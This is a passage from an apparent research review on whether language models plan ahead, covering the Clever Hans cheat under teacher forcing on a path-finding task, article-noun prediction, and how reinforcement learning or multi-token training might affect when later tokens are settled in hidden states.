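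3. The model learns this trick, which Bachmann and Nagarajan call the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's reactions.
4. The cheat explains every token but the first, so the later tokens no longer provide any signal for finding the right arm. The first node alone provides too little, and the model never learns to predict it.

When the model writes a path by itself, it guesses an arm and then follows it without error, usually to the wrong end. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes this mismatch between training and use as a further problem, in which one early mistake leads to others.

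Bachmann and Nagarajan then removed the correct previous tokens from the training input, so the model had to predict the whole path without them. Models trained this way could learn the first node. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that this method did not work consistently, but treats its successes as further evidence that teacher forcing causes the failure.

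Hanna and Ameisen apply the argument to articles. If a model fails to predict "an" before "accountant", the training text supplies the "an" anyway, and the model can still predict "accountant" well. But the failure still increases the model's loss on "an" itself. This may explain why planning appears much more readily for articles than for rhymes. Predicting the noun in advance directly improves the prediction of the very next token, and articles are common in English. In a couplet, the model can predict the rhyme word by looking back at the earlier text when it reaches the end of the line, and knowing the rhyme earlier helps only as far as it makes the words in between more predictable.

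Even for articles, training rewards accurate probabilities rather than commitment to one noun. Suppose the text is 60% likely to continue with "an accountant" and 40% likely to continue with "a bookkeeper". The best prediction for the article is then 60% "an" and 40% "a". Computing it requires weighing both nouns, but not choosing between them. If the model then samples "a", that sample selects "bookkeeper", which no earlier state had settled on.

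### Training on the model's own output

In reinforcement learning, unlike in teacher forcing, the model continues from its own earlier tokens. It receives a reward for the whole text, so an early token that makes a good ending impossible lowers the reward. Hanna and Ameisen conjecture that models trained on their own output in this way "may thus face more pressure to plan".

No one seems to have tested this directly yet. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) comes closest. It analyses reinforcement learning mathematically, again representing planning as finding a path through a graph. It compares policy gradient, a common method for tuning language models, with Q-learning, and finds that Q-learning can reach the best accuracy while keeping the outputs diverse. The analysis covers the paths a model writes, but not when they become fixed in its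 hidden states.

Comparisons between base and instruction-tuned models don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because instruction tuning usually combines it with training on written examples. A better test would patch the same boundary tokens in checkpoints of one model from just before and just after reinforcement learning. It would also have to control for the diversity of the model's answers. If reinforcement learning made a model give nearly the same answer every time, a probe could predict that answer earlier even if the model prepared for it no more than before.

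Other training methods explicitly reward predicting further ahead. *Thinking into the Future* (2026) has the model produce several hidden tokens at a position before it writes the next visible one, and trains them to match the tokens that come next in the text. The hidden tokens can attend to one another, so the prediction of a later token can influence the choice of the next one. Such training should make upcoming words easier to read from the model, but it may not make them harder to change. In Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' path-finding task, models trained to predict several tokens at once still carried traces of a correct path that they never wrote.
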